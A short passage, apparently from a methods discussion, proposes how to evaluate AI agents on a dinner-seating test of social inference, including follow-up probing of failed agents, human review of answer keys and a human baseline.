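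When an agent fails, evaluators could ask it in a separate conversation whether Ruth would be comfortable beside Daniel. If it answers correctly, it probably understood the remark but didn't use it in the plan, as GPT-5 seemed to do in SimpleToM. If not, it probably missed what the remark meant.

To avoid answer keys like the one for Isabella's trip, several people should read every version before any model does. Researchers should either drop the pairs on which the readers don't nearly all agree about who should sit where, or keep them and accept a clarifying question as a correct response. A second group should then take the whole test under the same conditions as the agents, keeping track of all six guests, because a busy human host might also overlook the flowers.
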